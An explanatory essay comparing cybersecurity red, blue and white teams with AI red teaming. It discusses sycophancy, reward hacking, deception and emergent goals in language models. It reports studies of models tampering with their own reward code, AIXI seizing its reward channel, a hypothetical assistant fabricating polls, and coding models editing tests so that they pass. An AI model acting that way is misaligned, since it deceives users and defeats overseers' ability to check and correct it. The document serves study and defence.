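# Cybersecurity team structures applied to AI model misbehavior: what transfers and what breaks

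## What do security teams do, and what is model misbehavior?

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission, as a real adversary would, to find its weaknesses. In computer security, a red team carries out the attacks, a blue team defends the system by monitoring it, detecting attacks and responding to them, and a white team sets the rules of the exercise and judges its outcome. During the early 2020s, the companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, adopted much of this structure and its names. They use it against intruders and abusive users, which is close to its original purpose. They also use it to look for failures that involve no attacker, such as a model flattering its users or misleading the people who built it.

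### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours of red and blue teams to the Prussian army. In 1812 the army adopted *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game by Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red still stood for the enemy, now the Soviet Union. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) credits the US military with the term "red-teaming". It also mentions a much older related role, the devil's advocate, who from the thirteenth century argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic church.

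Red teaming can still mean either questioning a case, as a devil's advocate does, or trying to beat an opponent, as a red team does in a war game. After the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq, the US military set up a school at Fort Leavenworth where officers learn to challenge their own side's assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues consider this critical thinking the real point of red teaming. Computer specialists adopted the narrower meaning of trying to beat an opponent, for a reason that dates back to the 1960s.

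The reason was time-sharing. Earlier computers ran one user's program after another. Time-sharing machines held several users' programs in memory at once, while the users sat at terminals out of sight of each other and of the operators. As MacKenzie and Pottinger recount in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997), RAND staff experimented for the government with ways round the controls of these machines. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, told a conference that programs "must be considered to be hostile". Peters had a specific gap in mind. Products on the market already stopped one program from writing into another's part of the memory, which is the sort of thing a bug does. They did not stop it from reading there, which is what a spy does. By 1972, according to a panel that advised the US Air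 Force, "tiger teams" of authorised intruders had succeeded whenever they tried to get past the controls of existing systems. (Majumdar and colleagues place tiger teams in the 1990s, which is about twenty years too late.)

By 1997 the military was running such attacks as full exercises with opposing teams. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) describes one in which an NSA red team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces, using off-the-shelf equipment and tools from the internet. A blue team from several agencies had to advise on the defence. The red team's chief targeting officer said afterwards that the red team had the defenders "on the run" by the third day and had used only about 30% of what it could have. The exercise also exposed confusion over who should respond to such an attack. In December 1998 the Defense Department created its first joint command for network defence,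 a forerunner of US Cyber Command.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed red teaming for AI in the sense security teams use, where one team carries out attacks and an optional blue team responds. AI developers later practiced it more loosely. According to Gillespie and colleagues, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recruited several hundred untrained crowdworkers and told them to "make the AI behave badly", while OpenAI asked more than 50 experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of high-risk models to share their red-team results with the government. President Trump has since rescinded the order.

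Between those two dates, over 2,000 volunteers had tried to make AI models misbehave at the hacker conference DEF CON. According to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, their challenges ranged from getting a model to expose a fake credit card number to getting it to confidently state a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. Any security team would recognise a leaked card number as a breach, but a model may give a confident wrong answer even when nobody is attacking it.

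### One exercise, from threat model to report

In early 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) carried out an authorized break-in of another federal agency's network. The case shows what each security team is for.

An exercise of this kind starts from a threat model, an explicit statement of who might attack and with what aims, resources and access. Here the imagined attacker was a skilled and patient foreign state, and most of the design follows from that choice. The red team gave no notice, copied the methods of sophisticated real groups, and measured how long an intruder could stay on the network before anyone found it. European banks undergo similar tests. The European Central Bank (ECB) sets the standard for them in its *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), which puts a phase of threat intelligence and scenario writing between the preparation and the attack. EU law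 has provided for such tests at designated financial firms since January 2025, as the ECB (2025) notes in its guide for the banks it supervises.

The white team sets the rules of engagement, meaning the scope, limits, legal protections and reporting duties of the exercise. NIST, the US national standards institute, gives two meanings in its official glossary entry, *white team*. In a staged contest, the white team helps to set the rules, scores both sides, keeps the contest from disrupting real work and draws the lessons afterwards. An unannounced attack on a live network cannot have a visible referee, so the term can also mean a few people who know about the attack beforehand and make sure it stays within bounds. CISA's "trusted agents" inside the target agency had this role. In European tests, the ECB gives a comparable job to a control team inside the bank.

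CISA's red team got into another agency through an unpatched device with a known flaw. A real attacker could have got in the same way, and the team promptly told the agency's trusted agents. The agency still took more than two weeks to install an existing patch.

According to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*, nobody on the blue team noticed the intrusion for five months. The agency collected, kept and analysed its logs poorly, and its decentralised teams and bureaucratic procedures hindered the defenders. It also relied on "known-bad" detection, which raises an alarm for malicious software or network activity that someone has already catalogued, but can miss an intruder who uses other methods.

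CISA's red team then met with the network defenders, system administrators and other technical staff to go through what had and hadn't worked, according to a summary circulated by the Virginia Fusion Center (2024). This is called purple teaming. The red and blue teams work together so that each finding quickly becomes a defence. Unlike a written report, this lets the attackers repeat a technique as often as the defenders like, while the defenders adjust their detector until the alarm goes off. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) provides for purple teaming in the closing phase of a test and, in a limited form, during the attack itself. The practice departs less from ordinary red teaming than its name suggests, because the definition in NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* already makes demonstrating what works for the defenders part of the red team's objective.

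The last step is to write up the results. In a European test, the red team and the blue team each write a report, and a plan for repairs follows. CISA published its findings in an advisory, which let organisations that had not taken part check themselves for the same faults.

Alongside these occasional exercises, security departments do continuous work. Monitoring staff collect and watch logs. Incident responders contain real intrusions, repair the damage and establish how they happened. Other staff handle reports of flaws from outsiders, ideally under coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a test at an infrastructure organisation where an earlier vulnerability disclosure programme had left behind a web shell, a small program for controlling a server remotely. The red team found it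 after phishing emails had failed to get them into the network, used it to get in, and reported it at once. Insider-risk programmes deal with people who do harm with their authorised access, on purpose or by mistake.

### How a language model learns, and how it goes wrong

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible next word is (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word). Billions of adjustable numbers determine these probabilities. In the first stage of training, developers feed the model an enormous body of text, and at each step an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next word more likely. After this stage, the model can imitate text well but is still a poor assistant.

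So a second stage follows, in which the model produces many answers, something scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score, called the reward, may come from people who pick the better of two answers, from another model that has learned to predict their choices, or, for programming tasks, from software that checks whether the code passes its tests. Developers choose the texts and the scoring method but don't program the model's conduct line by line, so the conduct that training reinforces may not be what they intended.

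Model misbehavior is anything a model does that its developers did not intend, whether or not anyone provoked it. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals a model acts on and the goals its developers or deployers intended. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on preventing severe harm from very capable AI, gives examples of the kinds of misbehavior that matter most here.

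*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. In an experiment that Shah and colleagues cite, users asked a model to comment on an argument and mentioned whether they liked it. The model's verdict matched the user's opinion 80% of the time. A likely source is the way people rate answers for training. If raters prefer answers that match their own views, training reinforces agreement.

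*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a training or test measure without doing what it was meant to capture. (Shah and colleagues call this "specification gaming".) In another experiment, researchers trained models in settings where small tricks were rewarded, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The models occasionally went on to tamper with the code that calculated their own reward.

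*Deception* occurs when a model leads people to believe something that conflicts with information the model has. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant to city planners that settles on one layout for every neighbourhood, fabricates polls supporting that layout and hides negative feedback.

*Emergent goals* are goals that training produces in a model without anyone intending them. Suppose developers reward a coding model whenever one of its changes goes into use. "Write good code" and "get changes accepted" both fit that reward, and they lead to much the same work while reviewers look closely. If the developers later come to trust the model and check less, a model that learned to get changes accepted will have easier ways to do so than writing good code.

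The flattery and tampering examples come from experiments, while the city planner and the coding model are thought experiments. In April 2025 Shah and colleagues called specification gaming very common. They were much less sure about long-term goals. They knew of models that had learned unintended goals, but had not yet seen one acquire a long-term goal in this way.

### Security, safety and four areas of risk

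Security deals with harm caused by an intelligent opponent, while safety deals with harm from any cause. CSET draws nearly the same distinction for AI but counts misuse under safety, which blurs the line because a person who misuses a model is also an opponent. The distinction affects what engineers have to prove. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one question in ten million, a safety engineer can ask whether that is rare enough given how people normally use it. A security engineer can't rely on that rarity, because an attacker will look for that question, ask it repeatedly and share it with others.

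Shah and colleagues build a whole classification on a closely related point: which actor, if any, has bad intent. They distinguish four areas.

| Area | What happens | Key driver of risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user intentionally has the AI system cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | A hacker gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure |
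| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | A system gives answers that survive human checking, though it knows they are wrong |
| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm without knowing that it will | The real world is complex | A system that runs a power grid overloads a line, unaware that the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, with no single one at fault | Incentives, culture and so on | Everyone relies on the same assistant for moral decisions, and values stop changing |

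Shah and colleagues add that their scheme "is not a categorization", because the areas overlap and leave gaps. A misaligned system that recruited a criminal to help it would fall under both misalignment and misuse. The scheme is meant to group risks that call for similar remedies. They want to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them. They want to address misalignment with better training and, in case that fails, safeguards that treat the AI system as an untrusted insider. They set structural risks aside because these often need new norms or institutions. They also set mistakes aside because, they argue, ordinary safety engineering copes well with them and defences strong enough for an adversary should stop accidents too. Their argument about mistakes is fair for catastrophes, which are their subject, but weaker for small amounts of bad advice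 given to millions of people, where there may be no such defences.

Whether a harmful output counts as misalignment depends largely on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues use very broadly. An AI system "knows" the reason for a harmful output if it could in principle predict that reason, which means the reason lies in the model or its training and not in the outside world. A joke about death that reaches a user at a funeral is a mistake, because nobody had told the system about the funeral. A verdict that shifts with the user's mood is misalignment, because something inside the model detects the mood and responds to it. A lending system that rejects minority applicants more often is also misaligned under this definition.

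This doesn't fit well with the label "The AI is an adversary". A biased lending system is not trying to defeat anyone. Neither is a sycophantic assistant, judging by the 80% figure, since it openly does what training reinforced. The label fits the imagined coding model far better, and Shah and colleagues describe that model as being in an adversarial relationship with its overseers. So only some of the failures in their second area involve something like an opponent. Researchers also disagree about whether training is itself a kind of contest between developer and model.

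CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, which draws on a workshop about AI testing, concedes that the language borrowed from cybersecurity "fails to map perfectly onto AI systems", and leaves open what it means to "break" a model. Security teams have spent half a century learning to deal with people who want to get into systems. Which of their methods still work when a model flatters, deceives or picks up a goal that nobody intended, and no such person is involved? Which methods fail, and why? Does it help to treat the model itself as the adversary?

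## Is there an adversary when nobody is attacking?

The "security mindset" is the habit of looking at a system as an attacker would. In *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional* (2008), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier writes that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail, and can't walk into a shop without noticing how they might steal from it. One of his examples is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier saw that he could paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police.

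A reader commenting on Schneier's blog post *The Security Mindset* (2008) objected that good engineers also have to think about failures, whether or not anyone intends them. That seems right, since bridge designers worry about wind and rust. Security differs because it also has to deal with an opponent who seeks out rare weaknesses. A saboteur, unlike wind, looks for a bridge's weakest joint and attacks it.

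When a chatbot flatters its users, no saboteur is involved, but researchers disagree about whether such failures arise the same way sabotage does.

### What AIXI would do with its reward

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest AI safety researchers, argued in *AI safety mindset* (2017), an essay for the reference website Arbital, that an AI system can act like an adversary without bearing anyone ill will, at least if it may become smarter than people. In his view, a system that searches hard enough for a high score will find the flaws in the scoring much as an attacker finds the flaws in a defence.

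His central example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an agent that can deal with any kind of task, though no real computer could run it. AIXI receives a number through a reward channel and picks the actions that will make that number highest. Hutter imagined that AIXI's creators would control the channel and train the agent by rewarding what they liked. Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, noticed that AIXI could score higher by seizing the channel from its creators and keeping the reward at its maximum for good than by pleasing them. Arbital doesn't treat this as a malfunction, because it follows from AIXI's formal definition.

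A point of logic lies behind the example. Anyone who expects a goal to produce good behaviour is claiming that every other way of pursuing the goal scores lower, and a single overlooked alternative refutes the claim. Yudkowsky compares this to the difference between two problems:

- Engineering: find a design that works.
- Security: find a design that survives *every* attack the opponents can think of.

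Bridges don't quite fit the first description, since a bridge has to survive every gust up to some strength. But nobody picks the gusts.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher, once suggested rewarding an AI for getting better at compressing what it senses. He expected this to lead to science and art, because finding a pattern in data lets you describe the data more briefly. Yudkowsky pointed out that the AI could earn more reward than any discovery about the real world would bring by setting up a device that encrypts an endless string of zeros and later reveals the key. The encrypted string looks like pure noise until the AI gets the key and can compress it to almost nothing.

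Yudkowsky also borrows the habit of fixing flaws that look harmless, which Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* describes. In one case that Arbital quotes, companies sent emails with a made-up return address at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. Somebody registered the domain and began receiving the replies, some of which contained bank statements or details of military bases in Iraq.

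It is doubtful that much of this carries over from AIXI to real models. AIXI pursues reward because Hutter defined it that way, whereas what a language model pursues depends on its training. The alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout argues that reward shapes a model but does not necessarily become its aim. TurnTrout imagines one child who wants its mother to judge that it works hard, and another who values working hard. The two behave much alike as long as the mother is cleverer than the child. AIXI resembles the first child. If training produces a model more like the second, Hay's discovery has little bearing on it, although developers may have trouble telling which kind they have.

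### Two worries under one name

A commenter on the Arbital essay complained that Yudkowsky had conflated two worries. In the first, developers train a system to optimise some target X, and it does so extremely well, but they are unhappy with the result. AIXI is an example. In the second, they train a system to optimise X but get one that pursues Y, something that was merely correlated with X during training. An example is the imagined coding model that learns to get its changes accepted rather than to write good code.

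The commenter was willing to assume, as a precaution, that maximisers might maximise very well. But they found it far more speculative to assume that any impressive piece of training might produce a malicious superintelligence, and said the essay had not defended that assumption. They thought most serious people would accept that a system can end up pursuing Y, but not that this resembles a security problem.

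Yudkowsky replied that getting X and regretting it resembles cryptography because developers have to foresee the best way of achieving X before the system finds it, so their search competes with the system's. If they rule out the bad solution they foresaw, they tend to get the nearest one they didn't rule out. He said that getting Y instead of X happens by default. Natural selection optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but humans have no explicit drive towards it and need technical training even to understand it.

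For systems that pursue Y, he saw two links to cryptography. An advanced system might deliberately pass itself off as pursuing X, and developers who have removed every difference they know of between X and Y have not shown that none is left. The first link involves an opponent that knows about the test and is trying to pass it. The second involves only unknown differences, and bridge designers face unknowns too. A search that pushes towards these differences could make them worse than a bridge designer's unknowns, even if no opponent is doing the searching.

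According to another comment in the thread, people who advise adopting a security mindset usually weigh extra work against the risk of attack, whereas in AI safety the choice is between different ways of failing. A safety method may fail because of a subtle flaw that only a suspicious person would notice, or because it makes AI so expensive to run, say a hundred times as much, that nobody uses it. The commenter guessed that early cryptographers had been in a similar position, and had needed workable ideas before it made sense to be paranoid about them.

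### Does training think back?

Quintin Pope, who wrote a long list of objections to Yudkowsky's pessimism in 2023, disputed the analogy itself. In the debate that followed, a reader suggested that computer security differs from other software engineering in "whether the system is thinking back". Pope accepted this test and said that the laws that govern training do not think back, so they are not adversaries. He conceded that a misaligned AI, once it existed, would think back, and that its developers would then need the security mindset.

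But Pope thought the real research problem was how to avoid creating such an AI, and that the field had made enormous progress on it. His evidence included a study of the language model RoBERTa. A model taught from a limited set of examples may learn a shortcut that fits those examples instead of the rule behind them. RoBERTa relied on shortcuts after a little initial training on text, but tended to use the grammatical rule after a lot of it.

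The reader agreed about the laws of training but thought the point settled little. Training is a search through possible programs for one that scores well on the chosen data. Whether the search ends in an adversary depends mostly on the data and the scoring, which developers have to choose in advance. The reader expected most choices to miss the narrow target of an aligned system, and concluded that developers need the security mindset to choose well.

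The disagreement comes down to how many plausible training set-ups lead to a misaligned system, and neither had a figure for this. The reader's argument also has a gap. Hitting a narrow target, such as landing a probe on the Moon, requires care, but suspicion is warranted only if something steers away from the target.

Pope added that a security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children to have good values. The reader suggested that he think about childproofing. I think both were right if "adversary" is taken loosely, but parents who lock up the bleach don't regard their toddler as an enemy.

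 They know that a toddler tries everything.

*Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who build things in the presence of much stronger optimisers have to spend a lot of extra time on security. A comment on the post attributes the problem to "loophole-finding optimization" and treats an adversary as only one possible result of it. Suppose a program has a dozen small bugs, none of them serious alone. If ordinary use triggers each bug one time in a hundred, independently of the others, it will trigger all twelve together once in 10²⁴ tries. An attacker can chain them on purpose. A powerful search for extreme results may also reach this combination, because extreme scores tend to occur under unusual conditions.

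Another participant answered that, without an adversary, "very low failure rates" describes the requirement more accurately than "security", and hoped that smaller failures would give warning of larger ones. A system unsure of its goal might also avoid extremes, since an extreme outcome is good under only a few of the goals it might have.

### What a learner does with a false assumption

*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, another forum post, tries to explain where the pressure comes from. Safety measures rest on assumptions, for instance that a model which learns only to predict text won't learn to plan far ahead. No attacker can make a true assumption false, so if all the assumptions are true, the developers are safe. But a superintelligence would learn better than the developers training it, and if one of their assumptions is false, it can discover that or one of its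 consequences. The developers would then be better off with a weaker learner. The post concludes that the situation is adversarial even though nobody in it means any harm.

Its best example is an experiment by the biologist Michael Wade, who repeatedly selected populations of insects for low numbers of adults. Some populations bred less, as one might have expected, but others took longer to develop, and in others the adults ate more of the eggs and larvae. The populations met Wade's criterion in different ways, although the insects were not trying to thwart him.

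A commenter objected that false assumptions can do harm in a nuclear reactor, which learns nothing, and that an intelligent system might realise an assumption was going to fail and do nothing about it. The second objection is more damaging. To show that a system will exploit a false assumption it can discover, the argument must also show that the system has something to gain by doing so.

The post describes a model that earns reward for writing good programs and loses some for every security hole the developers spot. According to the post, a program with an invisible hole earns full reward, so training reinforces writing invisible holes. But a program with no holes also earns full reward. Training will favour hidden holes only if they come with something else that raises the reward, such as speed. Sometimes they will, because a program that skips a safety check runs faster. Otherwise, the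 developers are still wrong to assume they can spot every hole, but training does not push the model to exploit that mistake.

### Show the exploit

Security people also habitually distrust arguments of this kind until somebody produces an example. The forum user lc (2023) recommends this habit to AI safety researchers in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*. "POC || GTFO" is a ruder version of "proof of concept or get out". A hacker earns no credit for arguing that a flaw exists, however convincingly, until someone demonstrates it, ideally in a real product and at least in a toy program.

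One of lc's reasons is that people remember the warnings that came true and forget the others, so those who predict trouble look wiser than they are. Another is that plausible attacks often fail on some small detail. In a story lc tells, a security researcher hears someone at a party describe a type of memory attack, and later warns a programmer that the language C lets outsiders corrupt a program's memory. They agree on a defence, but it is useless because neither understands how such an attack would work. In a second version, the programmer insists on a demonstration. The researcher spends eight weeks on it, finds that the original idea was wrong, and comes back with an attack that works, so they can at least design a defence against something real.

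Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues (2026), in *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, interviewed 16 people who write these demonstrations. One called them "purely demonstrations to get things fixed", and another valued them because they let others reproduce the problem. Interviews with 16 people who are proud of their craft can't establish that demonstrations get flaws repaired sooner, but they do confirm that the norm exists outside lc's story. One interviewee also reported that a full exploit they had written ended up in the wrong hands and harmed several organisations.

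Demanding a demonstration is reasonable when someone claims that a particular flaw exists, but much less so when a developer claims that a system has no serious flaws, because the developer should then carry the burden of proof. Security people don't always wait for a demonstration. Cryptographers held a conference on defences against quantum computers in 2006, when the best code-breaking result from such a machine was factoring 15 into 3 and 5. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, treats certain crashes as security flaws before anyone has exploited them, because so many similar crashes have proved exploitable. No sensible person wants a proof of concept for a misaligned superintelligence. But lc's minimum of a toy program is easy to meet for the more modest claim that selection can exploit flaws without any intent.

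### One thousand candidates

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models and wants the best one. Each has a true quality Q, which the developer can't see. The developer sees only a score S, which includes an error E:

S = Q + E

Let Q and E be independent, each following the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A candidate with a positive error looks better than it is. None of the candidates knows about the test or wants anything.

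The developer picks the candidate with the highest score. The variances of Q and E add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the winning score averages 1.41 × 3.24, or about 4.6. Quality and error have the same distribution and contribute equally to the score, so on average the winner's score is half quality and half error, about 2.3 of each. Only about one candidate in 90 has an error that large.

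The even split is the most likely way to reach such a score. The probability of a combination falls as Q² + E² rises, and for a given total Q + E, Q² + E² is smallest when Q and E are equal. A score of 4.6 is about 200 times as likely to come from a quality of 2.3 and an error of 2.3 as from average quality and an error of 4.6.

Picking the top scorer was still worthwhile. Its quality of 2.3 is far above average, although the highest quality among the 1,000 candidates is about 3.2. With a million candidates, the top scorer would average about 3.4 for quality and 3.4 for error. Under these assumptions, selecting from more candidates gives the developer a better model, but also a score that overstates the model's quality by more.

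This reassurance no longer holds if large errors are more common. Suppose that for one candidate in 100, chosen at random, the error has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1. The winner now scores about 15 on average, but its quality averages only about 0.2, hardly better than a random pick, because large errors are common enough for a candidate to win without high quality. The scoring still works as well as before for 99 candidates out of 100, so a developer who spot-checked a few dozen might not notice the problem. If the error distribution has still heavier tails, such as those of a power law, adding more candidates eventually brings the winner's expected quality back down towards the average.

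Training a language model favours whatever scores well, as a contest between 1,000 finished models does, but through many small adjustments. When raters mistake flattery for quality, they score it too highly, and training then favours it.

Unlike the errors in the example, real errors are often shared across tests. A second test helps a great deal when errors are independent. If the developer tests the winner again, its score falls from 4.6 to about 2.3 on average, which shows that the first score was inflated. If the developer tests every candidate twice and picks the one with the best average, the winner's quality rises from 2.3 to about 2.6. But if the same raters do both tests and like flattery both times, the second test repeats the first one's error.

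### Intent, selection and chance

With a small change, the same example covers both a developer who picks a candidate at random and a developer whose candidate can set its own error.

When the pick is random, errors are as likely to make the model look worse as better, and large ones are rare. The developer can rely on that rarity and follow ordinary engineering practice by measuring failure rates, leaving a margin, and having a backup. One example of a chance failure is a joke about death that happens to reach someone at a funeral. Chance failures may still justify great strictness when they would be disastrous and there is no second try. Arbital gives the example of NASA, whose programmers would not tolerate a crash in a space probe's software even if it took an unlikely alignment of seven planets to cause it. Yudkowsky offers this in support of something like a security mindset, but NASA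 is strict because of how bad a failure would be, and its example involves no attacker.

Selecting for the highest score also selects for behaviour that exploits flaws in the scoring, even when nobody intends it. Even rare errors matter, because selection favours the ones that raise the score. This justifies much of the security mindset. Before training starts, developers should attack their own scoring method and ask what else would score well, as Hay did with AIXI. They should ask outsiders to do the same, since people are reluctant to look hard for flaws in their own designs. They should take small faults in the scoring seriously, and keep some tests out of the selection process so that those tests stay independent. But selection gives them no reason to think that the model is hiding anything. The evidence so far suggests that sycophancy is this kind of problem, and a sycophantic model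 will flatter a tester as readily as anyone else.

A candidate that knows about the test and chooses its own error is an agent with intent. If it anticipates the second test, it can score 4.6 there too, so a good result is much weaker evidence than before. This justifies keeping the tests secret and adopting the full set of security habits, including a threat model that covers what the agent wants, knows and can access. Yudkowsky doubts that even these measures would work against an agent far cleverer than its developers, and would rather they never built one that wanted to do harm.

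Pope and his critics agree that training, which has no intent, could produce a system that does, but they disagree about how easily. Developers therefore have reason to adopt the habits that selection justifies whenever they train a model on a score, even if nobody has demonstrated an exploit. If someone claims that a particular model is already working against its developers, lc's demand for a demonstration is fair.

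## How much of security red teaming has AI red teaming adopted?

AI red teams have adopted the attack from security red teaming, but much less of the work around it. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) compare 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming, using the stages of a normal security exercise. All 99 AI papers describe an attack on an AI component. None of them reports any of these four stages:

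- *Pre-engagement*: the team and the system's owner agree on the scope, the threat model and the rules.
- *Scanning*: the team maps the machines and programs it might attack.
- *Vulnerability analysis*: the team works out which weaknesses are worth trying.
- *Cyber exploitation*: the team breaks in through ordinary software.

The cyber papers cover the stages better, but none of them describes an attack on an AI component.

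These counts probably exaggerate the gap. A search for papers on AI red teaming finds papers about attacks on AI, and a researcher who publishes a new way to attack chatbots has no client to agree a scope with. Companies may also do more than researchers write about. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes a team that has its own threat-modeling scheme and tries to imitate real attacks on whole products.

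Other reviewers have repeated this diagnosis without adding much evidence. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) reports that most AI red teaming concentrates on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules, and involves little threat modelling. But the review's source for this is a technical report by Sinha's group, which is also the source of the 99 and 69 papers.

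### From six exercises to 228

Two surveys with Michael Feffer as first author show how the practice has changed. The earlier one, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), examined six exercises and 104 papers and found no agreed definition of red teaming. All six exercises turned up harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Some experts had months, while crowdworkers had 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to return to whatever harm was easiest to produce. Feffer and colleagues warned that presenting red teaming as a solution to every risk came close to "security theater", meaning precautions that reassure people without protecting them.

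Feffer and colleagues also sorted the 104 papers by whether people would agree that an output was harmful. They found that 69 dealt only with outputs that people may disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with outputs that no properly working system should produce, such as leaked private data. They thought the disputed harms were getting too much attention. Security teams would probably agree, since everyone counts a leaked password as a failure. But people reasonably differ over how much encouragement an assistant should give, so a red team that followed this advice would spend less time on sycophancy.

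The later survey, in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), covers 228 exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. Parts of the security routine appear in this collection. Instructions for human red-teamers often include rules of engagement that prohibit certain actions, and some instructions define each category of harm in detail. Others leave harm undefined. Some teams publish their full instructions, while others report only that they did red teaming.

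The researchers then tested how much the instructions matter. They took instructions from five real exercises and had a model rewrite them to name one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An automated attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Instructions with examples of harm went with more successful attacks, and instructions with explicit definitions went with fewer. Very general and very specific instructions both did better than those in between. (What such success rates measure is a separate problem, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) takes up.)

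The 2026 team concludes that which risks an exercise covers is "a design decision rather than a discovery". That seems right, although it follows more from how people set up these exercises than from the 22,500 attacks, which all targeted harms the researchers had named beforehand. If a developer tells a red team to look for dangerous instructions, the team has no reason to report that the model also praised every bad idea they showed it.

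### The case for a merger

Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become a branch of cyber red teaming, mainly because a real attacker takes the easiest route. A chatbot or a self-driving car consists of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, so a team that attacks only the models, or only the software, is not imitating a real attacker.

They would start with the threat model. Cyber red teams profile particular attackers, including their goals, resources and usual methods, and update the profiles as new intelligence comes in. AI red teams often skip this step, and may then work hard to extract information that an attacker could have found with a web search.

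Rules of engagement set duties for both sides. The system's owner should state the purpose of the exercise, protect honest testers from legal action, and let them publish after a grace period. The red team should stay within the agreed limits, keep to the threat model, and report its findings responsibly. Sinha and colleagues criticize the usage policies of leading AI companies because they often don't protect honest testers from legal action.

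They also want shared tools. Security teams have collections such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, which bundle many attack programs and make tests easy to repeat, whereas most AI red-teaming tools are research code that nobody regularly maintains. Better tools would help, but they also influence what a team finds. CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design* gives the example of people hired to test a bank's security, who need lockpicks to test the doors but would do better without them when trying to talk their way past the staff.

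The last proposal concerns flaws that nobody knows how to fix. Programmers can repair most software flaws with a small change to the code, but Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix. Engineers therefore block the attacks they know about, make new ones harder to carry out, and add other layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating many AI flaws the same way. Red teams would report the general weakness as a class and each way of exploiting it as a separate entry, much as security catalogues list types of weakness separately from individual flaws.

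### What is left without an attacker

Opponents of a merger reply that AI systems are fundamentally different from other software. They want separate centres for coordinating reports of AI flaws and separate reward programmes for finding them, and they fear that merging with security would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming*, the panellist Gavin Klondike says that AI red teaming covers "safety, ethics, and system behavior, not just security".

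Sinha and colleagues answer that even if the systems differ in kind, their vulnerabilities don't, because attackers "do not delineate" between AI problems and software problems. This is a good argument against splitting up the defence of a system under attack, but it doesn't apply to sycophancy, where no attacker is looking for the easiest way in.

Their second answer is stronger. Parts that are safe on their own can be dangerous in combination, and engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts if they put the right controls around them. Both points hold even without an attacker. Suppose a coding model tends to edit the tests its program has to pass instead of fixing the program. The easiest remedy is to block the model from writing to the test files, which makes the tendency harmless. A team that examined only the model would miss this remedy.

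Their practical proposals also fare unequally:

- **Threat models** lose their subject. A developer still has to decide which failures matter most, but no hostile group's goals and methods can guide the choice.
- **Rules of engagement and mutual duties** survive almost intact. Someone who tests for flattery needs a scope, legal protection and a person who has to act on the results, even if the remedy is retraining the model.
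- **Tools** survive in part. Testers still need to keep logs and repeat their tests, but they have less use for a library of attacks.
- **Reporting by class** suits sycophancy very well. If a developer stops a model from praising bad poems, the model may still praise bad business plans, and a report on the whole class makes this harder to overlook. But making attacks more expensive is no remedy here, since a user who mentions being proud of a poem isn't mounting an attack.

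Sinha and colleagues discuss misalignment briefly. They note that it departs from ordinary threat models because "the software itself is presented as the adversary", and suggest a parallel with insider threats. They list reward hacking among the technical risks of AI models, alongside data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data. Unlike poisoning, reward hacking has no culprit for a red team to imitate. In September 2025 they judged that misaligned systems posed very little risk or showed misalignment only in artificial scenarios, which may be why their proposal offers so little on handling them.

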